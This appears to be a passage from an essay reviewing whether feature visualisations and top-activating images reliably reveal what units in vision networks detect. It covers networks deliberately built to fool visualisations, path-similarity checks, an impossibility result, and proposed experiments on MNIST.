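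In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) used the score on units of VGG-19, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a different score, which is high when a unit's top images show the same thing, and 71 people agreed with its rankings in 79% of comparisons. But Chiaburu and colleagues found that the units of DINO, a vision model, scored higher on this measure than sparse autoencoder features in every layer they tested, and lower on another measure, for which a language model describes a unit and then predicts its activations.

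### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues examined synthesised images without human participants. They used two methods to build the misleading networks mentioned earlier.

For the first method, suppose a unit with activation F detects feathers, and an unrelated unit with activation D detects doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier whose output E is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images, including unfinished ones. They then added a unit that computes

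$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

with a large constant k. If D = 5, F = 8 and k = 100, a photograph gives A = 0 + 8 = 8, which is the feather unit's activation. A synthesised image gives A = 5 + 0 = 5, the doughnut unit's activation. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut. When the researchers changed the pictures of all output units of GoogLeNet in this way, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

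Their other method needs no classifier. They added units to ResNet-50 with biases so negative that no training photograph activates them. Synthesised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so the search activates the added units, which then determine the picture. All 512 units in one layer gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Training could accidentally leave similar units in a network, like unit B in the earlier two-pixel example. Aligned digits make such units especially easy to build. A unit that responds only to pixels in MNIST's blank margin would never affect the network's answer for a digit, but it could dominate a search that can brighten the margin.

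### Comparing paths through the network

To check ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a synthesised image activates the same units on its way through the network as photographs of the same thing. They used output units of GoogLeNet, because each has a known class. For each earlier layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images and scaled it as

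$$\frac{S_{\text{synthesised}} - S_{\text{different}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{different}}}$$

S_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and S_different is the average for photographs of different classes. S_synthesised is the correlation between synthesised images and photographs of their intended class. For example, if S_same is 0.5, S_different is 0.3 and S_synthesised is 0.32, the result is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. A value of 1 means synthesised cats resemble photographs of cats as much as photographs of cats resemble one another, and 0 means synthesised cats resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do.

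The values were close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Differences in texture could explain the low values in early layers, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good visualisation should also match photographs in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail in this way. Photographs of classes absent from ImageNet still resembled other photographs of the same class much more than synthesised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore does not explain the failure.

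Differences in layout may explain some of the low scores, because the correlation compares activations position by position. An image with several scattered cats could score low even if it activates the right channels. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the problem. The experiment covered only ten classes, one network and Olah's method, and it did not test visualisations of hidden units.

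### What a maximum can reveal

The researchers also proved that knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest is generally not enough to predict its response to other images. For example, suppose two units respond to a one-pixel image, and both have their lowest activation, 0, when the pixel is 0 and their highest, 1, when it is 1. Their visualisations are identical, but at a pixel value of 0.5 one unit's activation is 0.01 and the other's is 0.99. Any single prediction based on the visualisations must therefore be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of the units.

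The proof assumes that every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and that the viewer knows which images produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. The viewer may also know something about the unit in advance.

| Known about the unit | Can the viewer predict its responses? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | No |
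| It is linear and has several input pixels | Not in general |
| Its activation changes only slowly as the image changes | Only whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
| It is linear and has one input pixel | Yes |

The result for linear units depends on how pixel values are limited. If each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, units with weights (3, 4) and (1, 6) both have a highest activation of 7 at (1, 1) and a lowest of 0 at (0, 0), so these extremes cannot distinguish them. If the image's norm is fixed instead, the image that most activates each unit is a scaled copy of its weights, so the two units have different images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The proof therefore does not undermine the 2009 method for first-layer units.

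The proof shows that visualisations of deeper units can mislead, but it does not establish how often they do. People's 82% accuracy in the first experiment does not contradict the proof, because their guesses may suit the particular units they saw. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on ImageNet makes such units more common.

There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, people were more accurate when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search, with a correlation of −0.36. A measure based on the whole search showed no relationship with accuracy. If networks trained on digits have deep units that are closer to linear, their visualisations could be more reliable, but this is untested.

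### Why real photographs can mislead too

Top-activating images pass the path check automatically because they are photographs, and the network processes them like other photographs. But passing does not show which part of an image the unit responds to, such as a bird or the branch it sits on. A realistic synthesised picture of a cow on grass would likewise pass even if the unit responds only to grass.

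The impossibility result also applies to top-activating images, because two units can share the same top images and respond differently to all others. Someone could create this situation by adding a unit with its bias set so that it is active only for the top 5% of photographs. The top nine would then show what the added unit detects, while the original unit would determine the response to the other 95%. The low accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that top images can be a poor guide even in an unaltered network.

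### The missing experiment on digits

All these experiments used networks trained on photographs. For digits, almost the only evidence that the 2009 visualisations succeeded is how they look. Erhan and colleagues checked that each synthesised image mainly activated its own unit, but they did not test whether the image predicted the unit's response to real digits.

Zhou and Klindt give a theoretical reason why training on digits might produce more interpretable units than training on photographs. A person writing a digit chooses the label before drawing the image, whereas photographs usually exist before anybody labels them. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the label comes first, each unit can represent exactly one underlying cause of variation in the images. Units may represent mixtures of causes if the image comes first. The proof requires exactly as many units as causes, and more classes than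 causes. MNIST has ten classes, so the proof covers at most nine causes, and handwriting probably varies in many more ways.

The human tests would need changes to work on digits. If a unit's strongest image is a 1 and its weakest is an 8, people could choose correctly from the overall shape, so both test images should show the same digit. In the task with covered squares, both squares should cover ink, because covering the blank margin changes nothing. Aligned digits of the same class activate similar positions, which would probably raise S_same in the path check.

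To test the effect of alignment, researchers could train the same convolutional architecture on two versions of MNIST, both with a larger black background. The digits would be centred in one version and randomly positioned in the other, with the same handwriting, labels and number of images. People would then do the prediction task without knowing which network a unit came from, using images synthesised by the same method for both networks. Researchers should use the same centred and shifted test digits for both networks and report results for centred and shifted digits separately, because centred digits may be easier to judge whatever the network has learned.

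A second pair of networks could test the effect of variety in the training images. Both would learn from the same number of photographs, with objects centred and equal in size, but one network's photographs would come from many more sources. Conditions without reference images, and others with random combinations of units, would show how much people can guess without information about a particular unit. Training several networks on each collection would show how much the results vary by chance.

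If people predicted responses less accurately for the network trained on shifted digits, this would suggest that aligning the digits makes visualisations more informative as well as cleaner. If the pictures became messier but people predicted equally well, the clean appearance of digit visualisations would be weak evidence of their usefulness.
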